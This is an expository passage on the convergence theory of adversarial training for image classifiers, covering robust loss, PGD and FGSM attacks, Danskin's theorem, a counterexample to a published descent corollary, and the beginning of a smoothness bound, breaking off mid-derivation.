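# Convergence of adversarial training when the worst-case input is found only approximately

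## What is adversarial training, and what would it mean for it to converge?

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the network fail. The standard setting is image classification. A classifier with parameters θ computes a score for each possible label of an input x and predicts the label with the highest score. A loss ℓ(θ, x) measures how badly those scores fit the correct label, which the notation omits because each training example keeps the same label throughout. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over n training examples x_1, …, x_n.

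Ordinary training is known to leave networks vulnerable to inputs perturbed to fool them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that reached 99.2% accuracy on new images. Adding one quickly computed perturbation to each image reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

To rule out such failures, one first has to fix which changes count. The perturbation set X_i contains the inputs near x_i on which the network must still predict the label of x_i. Most work uses an l-infinity ball of radius r, meaning all inputs that differ from x_i by at most r in every coordinate, so that no pixel moves by more than r. The robust loss is the average of the worst cases:

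Φ(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i max_{x ∈ X_i} ℓ(θ, x)

Adversarial training aims to minimise Φ over θ. This is a min-max problem, a minimum over parameters of a maximum over inputs. Mądry and colleagues made this formulation standard in 2017. Min-max problems are much older, and the theorem usually cited to justify the training algorithm goes back to J. M. Danskin's 1967 monograph on max-min theory and weapons allocation.

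### The training loop

The algorithm alternates between two steps.

1. Inner problem: hold θ fixed and, for each example in the current batch, search X_i for the input with the largest loss. Write x̂_i for whatever the search finds.
2. Outer step: hold the x̂_i fixed, treat them as ordinary training data, and replace θ by θ − η · (average of ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x̂_i)), where η is the outer step size.

Finding the worst-case input is hard because the loss of a deep network, as a function of x, has many peaks, and nobody has a fast general method for locating the highest one. So in practice, training uses a point returned by an attack instead of the true maximizer. An attack is any procedure that returns a point of X_i meant to have high loss.

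Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x̂_i = x_i + r · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x_i))

FGSM replaces the loss with its linear approximation at x_i. Each coordinate then contributes separately, so the best perturbation moves every coordinate by the full r in the direction given by the sign of its partial derivative. If the loss were linear in x, FGSM would solve the inner problem exactly with a single gradient computation.

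Projected gradient descent (PGD; strictly an ascent here, since the attack raises the loss) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

x^{k+1} = Π_i( x^k + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x^k)) )

Here α is the attack's step size, and Π_i moves any point outside X_i to the nearest point inside. For an l-infinity ball, this means clipping each coordinate. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point of the ball and used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, with r = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used 7 steps of size 2 with r = 8, both on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

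To test how close PGD gets to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search will not do much better than PGD. As they acknowledge, there could still be an isolated peak with a far larger loss that gradient methods fail to reach.

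The quantity that the loop actually works on is therefore the loss against the attack. If A(θ, x_i) denotes the point that attack A returns for example i, then

Φ_A(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ, A(θ, x_i)).

Since the attack always returns a point of X_i, Φ_A never exceeds Φ. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and certified training, a rival family of methods, as minimising an upper bound. Reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the worst-case loss falls, and with a weak attack adversarial training can fail completely. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM inputs, it classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

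### Four meanings of "converges"

Theorists have proved several different statements under the name of convergence, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

- **Reaching a stationary point of Φ**, where no small change of θ lowers the robust loss to first order. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, prove a result of this type. Under their assumptions the squared gradient of Φ, averaged over T steps, shrinks towards a floor, and the height of the floor depends on how imperfectly the attack solves the inner problem.
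- **Reaching low Φ_A.** Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, show that for a wide enough network, and for any attack whatever, Φ_A at some step comes within τ of the smallest Φ available near the starting weights.
- **Reaching low Φ.** Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, prove this for networks built from ReLU units (units that output max(0, z)), with a width and a running time that grow only polynomially.
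- **Stopping with a network that a verifier accepts**, where a verifier is a program that either proves the required property or finds an input that breaks it. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study a loop that runs until this happens, and for neural networks with bounded input sets they leave open whether it must ever stop.

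None of the other three implies that a verifier will accept the network. A stationary point can have a high loss, because a zero gradient doesn't limit the function's value. Φ_A is computed only at the points the attack returned, so it can be low even if a counterexample (an input in the specified set on which the network violates the property) lies elsewhere in X_i. Φ is an average over n examples, so it can be low even if one perturbation set contains a counterexample.

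There is at least suggestive evidence for the worry about stationary points. Mądry and colleagues report that small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. Training had converged in the everyday sense, but to a classifier that was wrong on the entire perturbation set for most images.

The theorem of Gao and colleagues holds for any attack, explicitly including one that returns x_i unchanged, in which case Φ_A is just the ordinary training loss. Serious attacks can also leave a gap between Φ_A and the worst-case loss. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built 26 networks containing 206 counterexamples that standard attacks miss. They trained each network both to give wrong answers at chosen points and, through adversarial training, to remove the counterexamples PGD could find.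 They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack found. Because those networks are artificial, they show that the gap is possible but are little evidence of how common it is. Tjeng and colleagues tested more natural examples, and their exact search found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack did across all the robust training procedures and architectures they considered.

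Low Φ comes closest to what a verifier checks, and a short calculation shows how low is sufficient. If the network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct label probability at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy loss there is at least log 2, about 0.69. One such input in any of the n perturbation sets makes Φ at least (log 2)/n, so a robust loss below that threshold excludes every counterexample in those sets. For n = 50,000 the threshold is about 0.000014. In principle, a theorem that guarantees Φ ≤ τ for any chosen τ covers this threshold, but it requires a wider network and more training steps as τ shrinks, and training runs do not normally aim that low.

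### Grading an inner solution

Convergence proofs also differ in what they ask of the attack. For a point x̂ in X_i there are four grades in use.

The most demanding measure of the approximation error is the distance to a maximiser, ‖x̂ − x*‖, where x* attains the largest loss in X_i. It is useful in proofs because if x̂ is near x*, the parameter gradients at the two points are usually close too. It fits real attacks less well, because the local maxima that Mądry and colleagues found for a single image had nearly equal losses but were about as far apart as random points of the ball.

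The value gap γ = max_{x ∈ X_i} ℓ(θ, x) − ℓ(θ, x̂) is the amount by which the attack underestimates the worst-case loss on example i, regardless of where x̂ lies relative to the true maximizer. Averaging γ over the training set gives Φ − Φ_A. Computing γ requires the true maximum, which the attack could not find.

The first-order gap δ is something one can compute. Let g = ∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x̂) be the gradient at the point found, and ask how much the loss could still rise within X_i if it were linear with that gradient:

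δ = max_{x ∈ X_i} ⟨x − x̂, g⟩

Wang and colleagues introduced this measure to adversarial training under the name FOSC (first-order stationary condition). On an l-infinity ball it has a closed form. Write x − x̂ as (x − x_i) − (x̂ − x_i). Only the first bracket depends on x, and by the same coordinate-by-coordinate reasoning as in FGSM its largest inner product with g is r times the sum of the absolute values of g, which is the l1 norm ‖g‖₁. Hence

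δ = r‖g‖₁ − ⟨x̂ − x_i, g⟩.

For example, with two pixels, r = 0.1, a gradient of (3, −1) and a displacement x̂ − x_i of (0.1, 0.1), δ = 0.1 · 4 − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2. The first pixel is already at the correct end of its allowed range. The second is at the wrong end, and moving it to the other end, a distance of 0.2 at slope 1, accounts for the whole gap.

The first-order gap is zero when every coordinate either has zero gradient or has moved as far as the ball allows in the direction that increases the loss. This is true at the global maximum, but also at every other local maximum and even at a local minimum inside the ball. The gap is also nearly zero wherever the loss is almost flat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists masked gradients and weak attacks among the reasons a model can appear robust when it isn't. Masked gradients can likewise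 make δ small when the input found is far from the worst case.

The last grade requires only that the input be a counterexample, which is a yes-or-no property nearly independent of the other grades. A counterexample just past the decision boundary can have a large value gap, because the same set may contain much worse inputs. Conversely, if the network is correct on all of X_i, even a perfect maximiser is not a counterexample.

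### Smoothness and strong concavity

Two conditions do most of the work in connecting these grades to the progress of training. A function is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes at most L times as fast as its argument. For the loss as a function of the parameters this reads

‖∇_θ ℓ(θ, x) − ∇_θ ℓ(θ′, x)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖.

Smoothness matters because a gradient describes a function only near the point where it is computed. L determines how far from that point the gradient remains reliable, which limits how large η can be. ReLU networks are not smooth, since the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Wang and colleagues assume smoothness anyway, citing results that very wide networks are nearly smooth.

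Strong concavity concerns the loss as a function of the input. It requires the loss to bend downward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature μ:

ℓ(θ, x′) ≤ ℓ(θ, x) + ⟨∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x), x′ − x⟩ − (μ/2)‖x′ − x‖²

A strongly concave function has exactly one peak in X_i. Setting x = x̂ and x′ = x* in the inequality and dropping the last term gives γ ≤ δ, so δ, which can be computed, bounds γ, the gap that matters. A small δ also forces x̂ to lie close to x*. But strong concavity is a lot to assume. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss along straight lines between local maxima for the same image is convex, with a dip in the middle, which is the opposite of what strong concavity requires.

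### Kinds of verifier

An attack can find counterexamples but cannot prove that there are none. Boetius and colleagues call this kind of tool a falsifier. A complete verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists and otherwise proves that there is none. Tjeng and colleagues, for instance, used one to check an MNIST classifier on every test image with r = 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proved the classifier robust on the rest. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they over-approximate the set of outputs the network can produce, but they leave some cases undecided. A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves cases undecided, though a longer limit will resolve more of them.

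Among complete verifiers, an optimal verifier returns the counterexample with the largest violation, and an early-exit verifier returns the first one it finds. Early exit is the natural design because the verification task is finished once any counterexample is found. The leading method, branch and bound, splits the input set into pieces and continues until it has certified every piece or found a real counterexample in one of them (*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, 2025). The field's annual competition also rewards early exit, since a valid counterexample earns ten points however small the violation (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Boetius and colleagues had to modify an existing tool to get an optimal verifier for their experiments.

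A verifier's acceptance does not guarantee that the deployed network is robust. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network runs in floating point, and Ladner and colleagues note that the status of inputs very close to the boundary can depend on how the network is executed. Verifier implementations also have bugs. Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to show that several well-known verifiers certified networks that were not robust.

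The inner problem of adversarial training is to find the input that maximises the loss ℓ, and even a bug-free optimal verifier can return a different input. For classification, the verifier usually measures violation by the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels, and returns the input with the lowest margin. With two labels, this input also has the largest cross-entropy loss, but with more than two, cross-entropy depends on the scores of all the wrong labels, so the most-violating counterexample may not maximise ℓ.

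## When does the gradient at a worst-case input show how to lower the worst-case loss?

The outer step lowers the loss at x̂_i, the input that the attack found for the current parameters θ. Once θ changes, a different input may be the worst one. So even if the attack finds a true maximiser every time, we still need to know whether a gradient step at that maximiser reduces the worst-case loss or only changes which input is worst. Mądry and colleagues answered this question using a classical theorem of Danskin's, which is correct, and a corollary of their own, which is false.

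It is enough to look at a single training example. Let X be its perturbation set and φ(θ) = max_{x ∈ X} ℓ(θ, x) its worst-case loss, so that Φ is the average of n such functions. The slope of φ at θ in a direction d is

φ′(θ; d) = lim (φ(θ + td) − φ(θ)) / t, as t shrinks to zero through positive values.

This slope is one-sided because it describes how φ changes along d, not along −d. If it is negative, d is a descent direction, and every short enough step along d lowers φ.

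### Danskin's theorem

The theorem has three conditions. X must be compact, which for a set of images means closed and bounded. The loss ℓ must be continuous in θ and x jointly. And the gradient ∇_θ ℓ must exist everywhere and also be continuous in θ and x jointly. Let M(θ) be the set of all maximisers at θ. Then φ has a slope in every direction, and

φ′(θ; d) = max_{x ∈ M(θ)} ⟨d, ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x)⟩.

The loss gradient at each maximiser gives the slope of that maximiser's loss along the direction d. The slope of the worst-case loss along d is the largest of these, so it comes from the maximiser whose loss rises fastest or, if they all fall, falls slowest.

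The proof squeezes the slope between two bounds. For the lower bound, pick any maximiser x* at θ. At θ + td the worst-case loss is at least the loss at x*, and at θ the two are equal, so

φ(θ + td) − φ(θ) ≥ ℓ(θ + td, x*) − ℓ(θ, x*).

If we divide by t and let t shrink to zero, the right-hand side becomes ⟨d, ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x*)⟩. This holds for every maximiser x*, so the slope is at least the largest of these inner products.

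For the upper bound, let x_t be a maximiser at the new parameters θ + td. Now the worst-case loss equals the loss at x_t after the move and is at least the loss at x_t before it. Hence

φ(θ + td) − φ(θ) ≤ ℓ(θ + td, x_t) − ℓ(θ, x_t) = t⟨d, ∇_θ ℓ(θ + sd, x_t)⟩

for some s between 0 and t, by the mean value theorem. As t shrinks, compactness guarantees that the points x_t accumulate at some point x̄ of X. Continuity of ℓ makes x̄ a maximiser at θ. Continuity of the gradient then makes the inner product approach ⟨d, ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x̄)⟩, which cannot exceed the largest inner product over M(θ). The two bounds agree, and that proves the formula.

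An l-infinity ball is compact, so ordinary adversarial training meets the first condition, but some variants may not. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) trains against probability distributions over perturbations instead of single perturbations. The space of those distributions may not be compact, so the paper adds assumptions before proving a similar result.

The gradient condition is more of a problem because a ReLU network's gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the jumps occupy a set of measure zero, so training will never encounter them. That argument is reasonable for inputs drawn at random, but an attack searches for inputs with high loss. Within each region where no unit switches, the network's scores are linear in x and the cross-entropy loss is convex in x, so the largest loss in the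 region occurs at one of its corners, which can lie exactly where a unit switches.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) therefore uses a more general version of the theorem, which allows losses that are not differentiable in θ as long as they change at a bounded rate near each point. It replaces the gradient with the subdifferential, a set of vectors that play the role of gradients at a kink. (For the absolute value function at zero, this set is the interval from −1 to 1.) Finding a member of the set still requires at least one global maximiser. The paper warns that an input that is not a global maximiser can yield a zero direction, which stops gradient descent even though the robust loss could still fall. For example, the loss bx with x in [−1, 1] has gradient x with respect to b, so an attack that kept returning x = 0 would never change b, however large the worst-case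 loss |b| was.

### One maximiser or several

If M(θ) contains a single point x*, the maximum in Danskin's formula has only one candidate. The slope of φ in any direction d is then ⟨d, g⟩, where g = ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x*), so φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to g. The slope along −g is −‖g‖², so unless g is zero, a small enough step in that direction lowers the worst-case loss. The formula has no term for how x* moves as θ changes, so training does not have to differentiate through the attack.

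When the loss has more than one maximiser, the worst-case loss may not have a gradient. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020), which proves a closely related theorem for image generators, notes that Danskin's conditions in general guarantee only directional derivatives. Some work on robust training has been less careful. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states Danskin's theorem as an equality between the gradient of the maximum and the gradient at a maximiser, without requiring the maximiser to be unique. It does acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem inexactly.

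Another version of Danskin's theorem assumes that ℓ is convex in θ for every x, and it handles several maximisers more gracefully. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses this version to analyse a model of Gaussian data. Under convexity, φ is itself convex, and its subdifferential is the convex hull of the gradients at the maximisers, meaning all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In particular, the gradient g at any single maximiser satisfies

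φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + ⟨g, θ′ − θ⟩ for every θ′.

This inequality is useful even though it doesn't make −g a descent direction. Suppose θ′ has a lower worst-case loss than θ. Expanding the square and applying the inequality gives

‖θ − ηg − θ′‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖² − 2η(φ(θ) − φ(θ′)) + η²‖g‖².

If η is less than 2(φ(θ) − φ(θ′))/‖g‖², the right-hand side is smaller than ‖θ − θ′‖², so the step brings the parameters closer to θ′. Thus, for any θ′ with a lower worst-case loss, a small enough step reduces the distance to θ′, although it may increase the worst-case loss. For convex losses, the gradient at one maximiser is therefore enough to make progress as measured by distance, but not necessarily by the value of φ. This argument does not apply directly to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters.

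### The corollary and its flaw

In the appendix to their paper, Mądry and colleagues state Danskin's theorem correctly, including the uniqueness condition for an ordinary gradient. They then derive a corollary without that condition. They claim that if x* is any maximiser and h = ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x*) is not zero, then −h is a descent direction for φ.

Their proof applies the theorem to the direction h. Since x* is one of the maximisers, the largest inner product is at least ⟨h, h⟩, so

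φ′(θ; h) ≥ ‖h‖² > 0.

That much is right: moving along h raises the worst-case loss. They conclude that moving along −h must lower it, which would follow if φ had an ordinary gradient at θ. At a kink a function can rise in both directions, as the absolute value function does at zero. Applying the theorem to −h itself gives

φ′(θ; −h) = max_{x ∈ M(θ)} ⟨−h, ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x)⟩ ≥ −‖h‖².

This inequality gives only a lower bound on the directional derivative, whereas showing that −h is a descent direction requires an upper bound below zero. The step −h reduces the loss at x*, but φ falls only if the loss also falls at every other maximiser. To first order, this happens exactly when h has a positive inner product with the gradient at each of those maximisers.

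The same argument does work for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) studies an adversary who alters both the input and the model and wants the loss to be small for some allowed input. The slope of the minimum in a given direction is the smallest inner product of that direction with the gradients at the minimisers. Any single minimiser therefore gives an upper bound, so if h is the gradient at one of them, the slope along −h is at most −‖h‖². The argument does not carry over to a maximum because lowering one of several equal losses lowers their minimum, but all of them must fall to lower their maximum.

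*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary in the Mądry paper. It shows that stepping against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the robust loss, whatever the learning rate. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, teaches a very short version in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023). The loss is bx with x in [−1, 1], so the worst-case loss is |b|. At b = 0 every x is a maximiser. Choosing x = 1 gives a nonzero gradient of 1 with respect to b, but a descent step makes b negative, which raises |b|.

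One might object that b = 0 is already the minimum of |b|, so no direction could have helped. A second parameter answers this.

### A worked example

Let the parameters be θ = (a, b) and the loss a + 2bx, with x in [−1, 1]. The worst x has the same sign as b, so

Φ(a, b) = a + 2|b|.

Lowering a always lowers Φ. The gradient of the loss at an input x is (1, 2x).

At (0, 0), all inputs tie and Φ = 0, so x = 1 is a maximiser. If the attack returns it, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of size η against this gradient leads to (−η, −2η), where Φ = −η + 4η = 3η. The robust loss therefore rises for every positive η, even though the loss at x = 1 falls to −5η. The gradient at x = −1 is (1, −2), whose inner product with (1, 2) is 1 − 4 = −3, so the step that lowers the loss at x = 1 raises it at x = −1. A step in the direction (−1, 0) would lower the loss at every input.

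If training carries on, however, and the attack picks x = 1 whenever there is a tie, the picture changes:

| Steps taken | a | b | Input used for the next step | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (tie) | 0 |
| 1 | −η | −2η | −1 | 3η |
| 2 | −2η | 0 | 1 (tie) | −2η |
| 3 | −3η | −2η | −1 | η |
| 4 | −4η | 0 | 1 (tie) | −4η |

Every other step raises the robust loss Φ by 3η, and the step after it lowers Φ by 5η, so Φ falls by 2η over each pair of steps. Two steps along (−1, 0) would lower Φ by the same amount, because the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0).

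The loss here is linear in the parameters, and therefore convex, so the distance argument also applies. The first step raises Φ, but for any η below 2/5 it moves the parameters closer to the better point (−1, 0), where Φ = −1. The squared distance to that point falls from 1 to (1 − η)² + 4η² = 1 − 2η + 5η².

The corollary can reasonably be defended against the problem of exact ties, much as in the reply about ReLU units. Under Danskin's conditions, φ changes at a bounded rate near every θ, so it has an ordinary gradient except on a set of parameters of measure zero. Where that gradient exists, every maximiser gives the same gradient, so the corollary holds. In the example, the corollary fails only on the line b = 0, which training from a random start would almost surely never hit.

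The defence is correct, but training takes steps of a definite size, and near-ties cause the same trouble. Take b = 0.1 and a = 0. The maximiser is now unique, x = 1, and Danskin's theorem gives an ordinary gradient, (1, 2). The step leads to (−η, 0.1 − 2η), where

Φ = −η + 2|0.1 − 2η|,

compared with Φ = 0.2 before. For η up to 0.05, b stays nonnegative and Φ falls by 5η. Beyond that, b changes sign and Φ = 3η − 0.2, which is below 0.2 only if η is less than 2/15, or about 0.133. With η = 0.2 the robust loss goes from 0.2 up to 0.4 and then down to −0.2, the same zigzag as before, though no exact tie ever occurs. For a general positive b the limit is 4b/3, which shrinks to nothing as b approaches the tie.

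To see where the limit on η comes from, suppose the loss is largest at one input and smaller by κ at a second, with parameter gradients g₁ and g₂. A step of size η against g₁ changes the loss at the second input by −η⟨g₁, g₂⟩, to first order. If the inner product is negative, that loss rises, and it exceeds the old maximum once η is greater than κ/|⟨g₁, g₂⟩|. At b = 0.1, the losses at the two ends of the interval are 0.2 and −0.2, so κ = 0.4. Since |⟨g₁, g₂⟩| = 3, the limit is 0.4/3 = 2/15, as before.

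Near-ties seem to be common in real networks. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, reports that distant perturbations have similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues saw in their restarts. He presents this as a sign that maximisers are typically not unique. Similar losses show only that many inputs are nearly tied, but for a training run with a fixed step size, near-ties are almost as bad as exact ties. The missing evidence is the angle between the parameter gradients at these inputs, since near-ties do no harm if the gradients mostly point the same way.

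### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues also use the theorem to construct Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which does lower the worst-case loss. They form the convex hull of the gradients at all the maximisers, find the shortest vector p in it, and update along −p.

Because p is the point of the convex set C closest to the origin, every g in C satisfies ⟨p, g⟩ ≥ ‖p‖²; otherwise, moving slightly from p towards g would give a shorter vector in C. So the slope along −p, which is the largest value of ⟨−p, g⟩ over g in C, is at most −‖p‖², and −p is a descent direction unless p is zero.

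No direction gives a steeper descent than −p. For any d of length one, the slope is at least ⟨d, p⟩, since p is a weighted average of the gradients and an average can't exceed the maximum. And ⟨d, p⟩ is at least −‖p‖, which is the slope along −p rescaled to length one. If p = 0, the same argument shows that the slope is nonnegative in every direction, so θ is a stationary point. The length of p can therefore be used to measure stationarity, as the length of the gradient is for a function without kinks.

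In the worked example at (0, 0), C is the line segment from (1, −2) to (1, 2), and its shortest vector is (1, 0). DDi moves along (−1, 0) and lowers Φ by η at every step, without the zigzag.

In practice nobody can list every maximiser. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to language classifiers, describes the finite version. An attack supplies M adversarial examples with gradients g_1, …, g_M, and the algorithm looks for nonnegative weights α_1, …, α_M, summing to one, that minimise

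‖α_1 g_1 + … + α_M g_M‖.

The weighted sum is then used in place of p. Choosing the weights is a small quadratic problem in M unknowns, and most of the computation goes into finding the M examples and their full parameter gradients.

The guarantee depends on having the right examples. In the worked example, x = 1 and x = −1 suffice, because weighting their gradients equally recovers (1, 0). But suppose two runs of the attack end on the same side, at x = 1 and x = 0.5. Both points are exact maximisers at (0, 0), with gradients (1, 2) and (1, 1). The shortest convex combination of these gradients is (1, 1), and a step of size η against it leads to (−η, −η), where Φ = η. The update raises the robust loss again because a finite sample of exact maximisers can omit one that is needed, in this case x = −1.

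Using several examples can help when inputs are not exactly tied for the worst case. At b = 0.1, an algorithm that used only the true maximiser would follow (1, 2) and lower Φ only for η below 2/15. If its sample also included x = −1, which is not a maximiser, it would follow (1, 0) and lower Φ for any η.

### Does the missing descent matter in training?

Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with ordinary PGD training. On a synthetic two-dimensional problem, where one can track the robust loss over 50 iterations, they found that DDi gave better directions. They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), including a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network.

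According to Cevher, the comparison on CIFAR-10 had one stage in a setting that the theory covers and another that was an ablation. The ablation put back ReLU units, momentum, and batch normalisation, which are common in practice but left out of the theory. Momentum adds a fraction of earlier updates to each new one. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output by its mean and spread over the current batch, so the loss on one example depends on the other inputs in the batch. The worst case for one example then depends on the perturbations chosen for the others, and the robust loss is no longer an average of separate maxima.

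For networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, Latorre and colleagues report that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that DDi was more stable. For networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD still performed better, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. This limitation is important because most practitioners of the time would have used ReLU units and batch normalisation. DDi also needs more computation per update, because it finds several maximisers instead of one, so comparing the methods epoch by epoch favours DDi.

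In his lecture, after calling the corollary wrong, Cevher remarks that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. The evidence doesn't support concluding from the counterexample that adversarial training is broken.

One reason, suggested by the worked example, is that successive gradients on either side of a kink can average out to a good direction even when each is bad by itself. Momentum would strengthen this effect because it explicitly averages successive updates. Averaging over examples should also help. If one example in a batch of a hundred is at a tie and the other ninety-nine have gradients near (1, 0), the batch gradient is close to (1, 0) whichever maximiser the attack picks for the tied example. These explanations are plausible, but the published comparison does not isolate them.

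As empirical support, Mądry and colleagues reported that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training. This is decent evidence that the method makes progress, but it can't show that each step was a descent step for Φ, because the curves record the loss on the examples the attack found rather than Φ itself. On CIFAR-10, the curve also drops sharply whenever they cut the training step size η. Zigzagging across kinks would produce such drops, because the height of the zigzag is proportional to η, but so would the ordinary noise of training on small batches.

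What theory needs, then, is a measure of progress that tolerates temporary rises in Φ, and convergence proofs for functions with kinks supply one.

### The reply for local maxima

All of this assumes that the attack finds a global maximiser. PGD usually stops at a local one, which Danskin's theorem does not cover because the sets M(θ) contain only global maximisers. Mądry and colleagues propose replacing the perturbation set X with a smaller set X′ on which the point found, x̂, is the global maximiser. Danskin's theorem, applied to X′, then shows that the gradient at x̂ gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss over X′. They argue that if x̂ fools the network, a step in that direction reduces the loss at that adversarial example and so makes progress towards a robust model.

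The argument holds for one step, at least if x̂ is the only maximiser in X′. But it proves very little, because it allows X′ to be the single point x̂. The "worst-case loss over X′" is then the loss at a fixed input, and the claim reduces to the fact that gradient descent lowers the loss at the input where one computes the gradient, even if that input was chosen at random.

The argument fails over many steps because the attack runs again after each update and finds a new point, which requires a new X′. Step t lowers φ_t, the worst-case loss over the restricted set used at that step, but step t + 1 lowers a different function, φ_{t+1}. When the restricted set changes, the worst-case loss over it can rise, and the argument doesn't bound the increase. Proving convergence this way would require a single function that decreases at every step, or at least on average, and the restricted losses don't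 provide one.

For the one-parameter loss bx, training can fail to lower the robust loss even when the attack finds the unique global maximiser at every step. Suppose b starts at η/2. The maximiser is x = 1, where the gradient is 1, so the update moves b to −η/2. The maximiser is then x = −1, where the gradient is −1, so the next update returns b to η/2. Each update lowers the loss at the attacked input from η/2 to −η/2, but the robust loss |b| stays at η/2 and never reaches its minimum of zero.

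This cycle does little damage because it is only as wide as the step, so a smaller η shrinks it. More drastic updates can cycle on a larger scale. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treat adversarial training as a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns, each responding optimally to the other's last move. They prove that this process may fail to converge even for a linear classifier, on a simple statistical model of data with robust and non-robust features. The game nevertheless has a robust solution at its unique pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by deviating alone. Repeatedly defeating the latest attack therefore does not guarantee progress towards a robust classifier, even when one exists. The result does not rule out convergence for small gradient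 steps, because the classifier in this game reoptimises completely at each turn.

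## How much error does an imperfect attack cause when the inner problem has a single peak?

If the loss is strongly concave on each perturbation set, it has exactly one peak there. The worst-case input then moves only slightly when θ changes slightly, so the robust loss has a gradient everywhere and none of the kinks that cause zigzagging. Wang and colleagues assume strong concavity and prove that training reduces the gradient of Φ to a floor proportional to the attack's first-order gap δ. They adapt a proof from *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017), which obtains the single peak by changing the objective instead of assuming it.

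Besides strong concavity with constant μ, Wang and colleagues assume three bounds on how fast gradients change:

- L_θθ bounds how fast the parameter gradient ∇_θ ℓ changes as θ changes.
- L_θx bounds how fast the parameter gradient changes as x changes.
- L_xθ bounds how fast the input gradient ∇ₓℓ changes as θ changes.

The analysis also assumes that the batch gradient, computed at the true maximisers, has variance at most σ² around ∇Φ, and that the attack's first-order gap is at most δ on every example at every step.

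### Why the robust loss is smooth

Take one training example and let x₁ and x₂ be its maximisers at θ₁ and θ₂. We write the strong concavity inequality at θ₂ twice, once starting from x₂ and once from x₁, and add the two. The gradient term at x₂ is at most zero, since x₂ is the maximiser at θ₂ and no direction into the set raises the loss to first order. That leaves

μ‖x₁ − x₂‖² ≤ ⟨∇ₓℓ(θ₂, x₁), x₂ − x₁⟩.

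At θ₁ the corresponding inner product, ⟨∇ₓℓ(θ₁, x₁), x₂ − x₁⟩, is also at most zero, because x₁ is the maximiser there. So the right-hand side can be positive only because the input gradient at x₁ changed between θ₁ and θ₂, and that change is at most L_xθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Hence μ‖x₁ − x₂‖² ≤ L_xθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖, or

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ (L_xθ/μ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the parameter gradient at the maximiser. When θ changes, this gradient changes directly, at a rate of at most L_θθ, and also because the maximiser moves, at a rate of at most L_θx · L_xθ/μ. So Φ is smooth with constant

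L = L_θx L_xθ/μ + L_θθ.

A flat peak has a small μ and can move a long way after a small update, which makes L large.

### From the first-order gap to the gradient error

Now hold θ fixed and compare the attack's point x̂ with the maximiser x*. Adding the strong concavity inequalities for these two points gives

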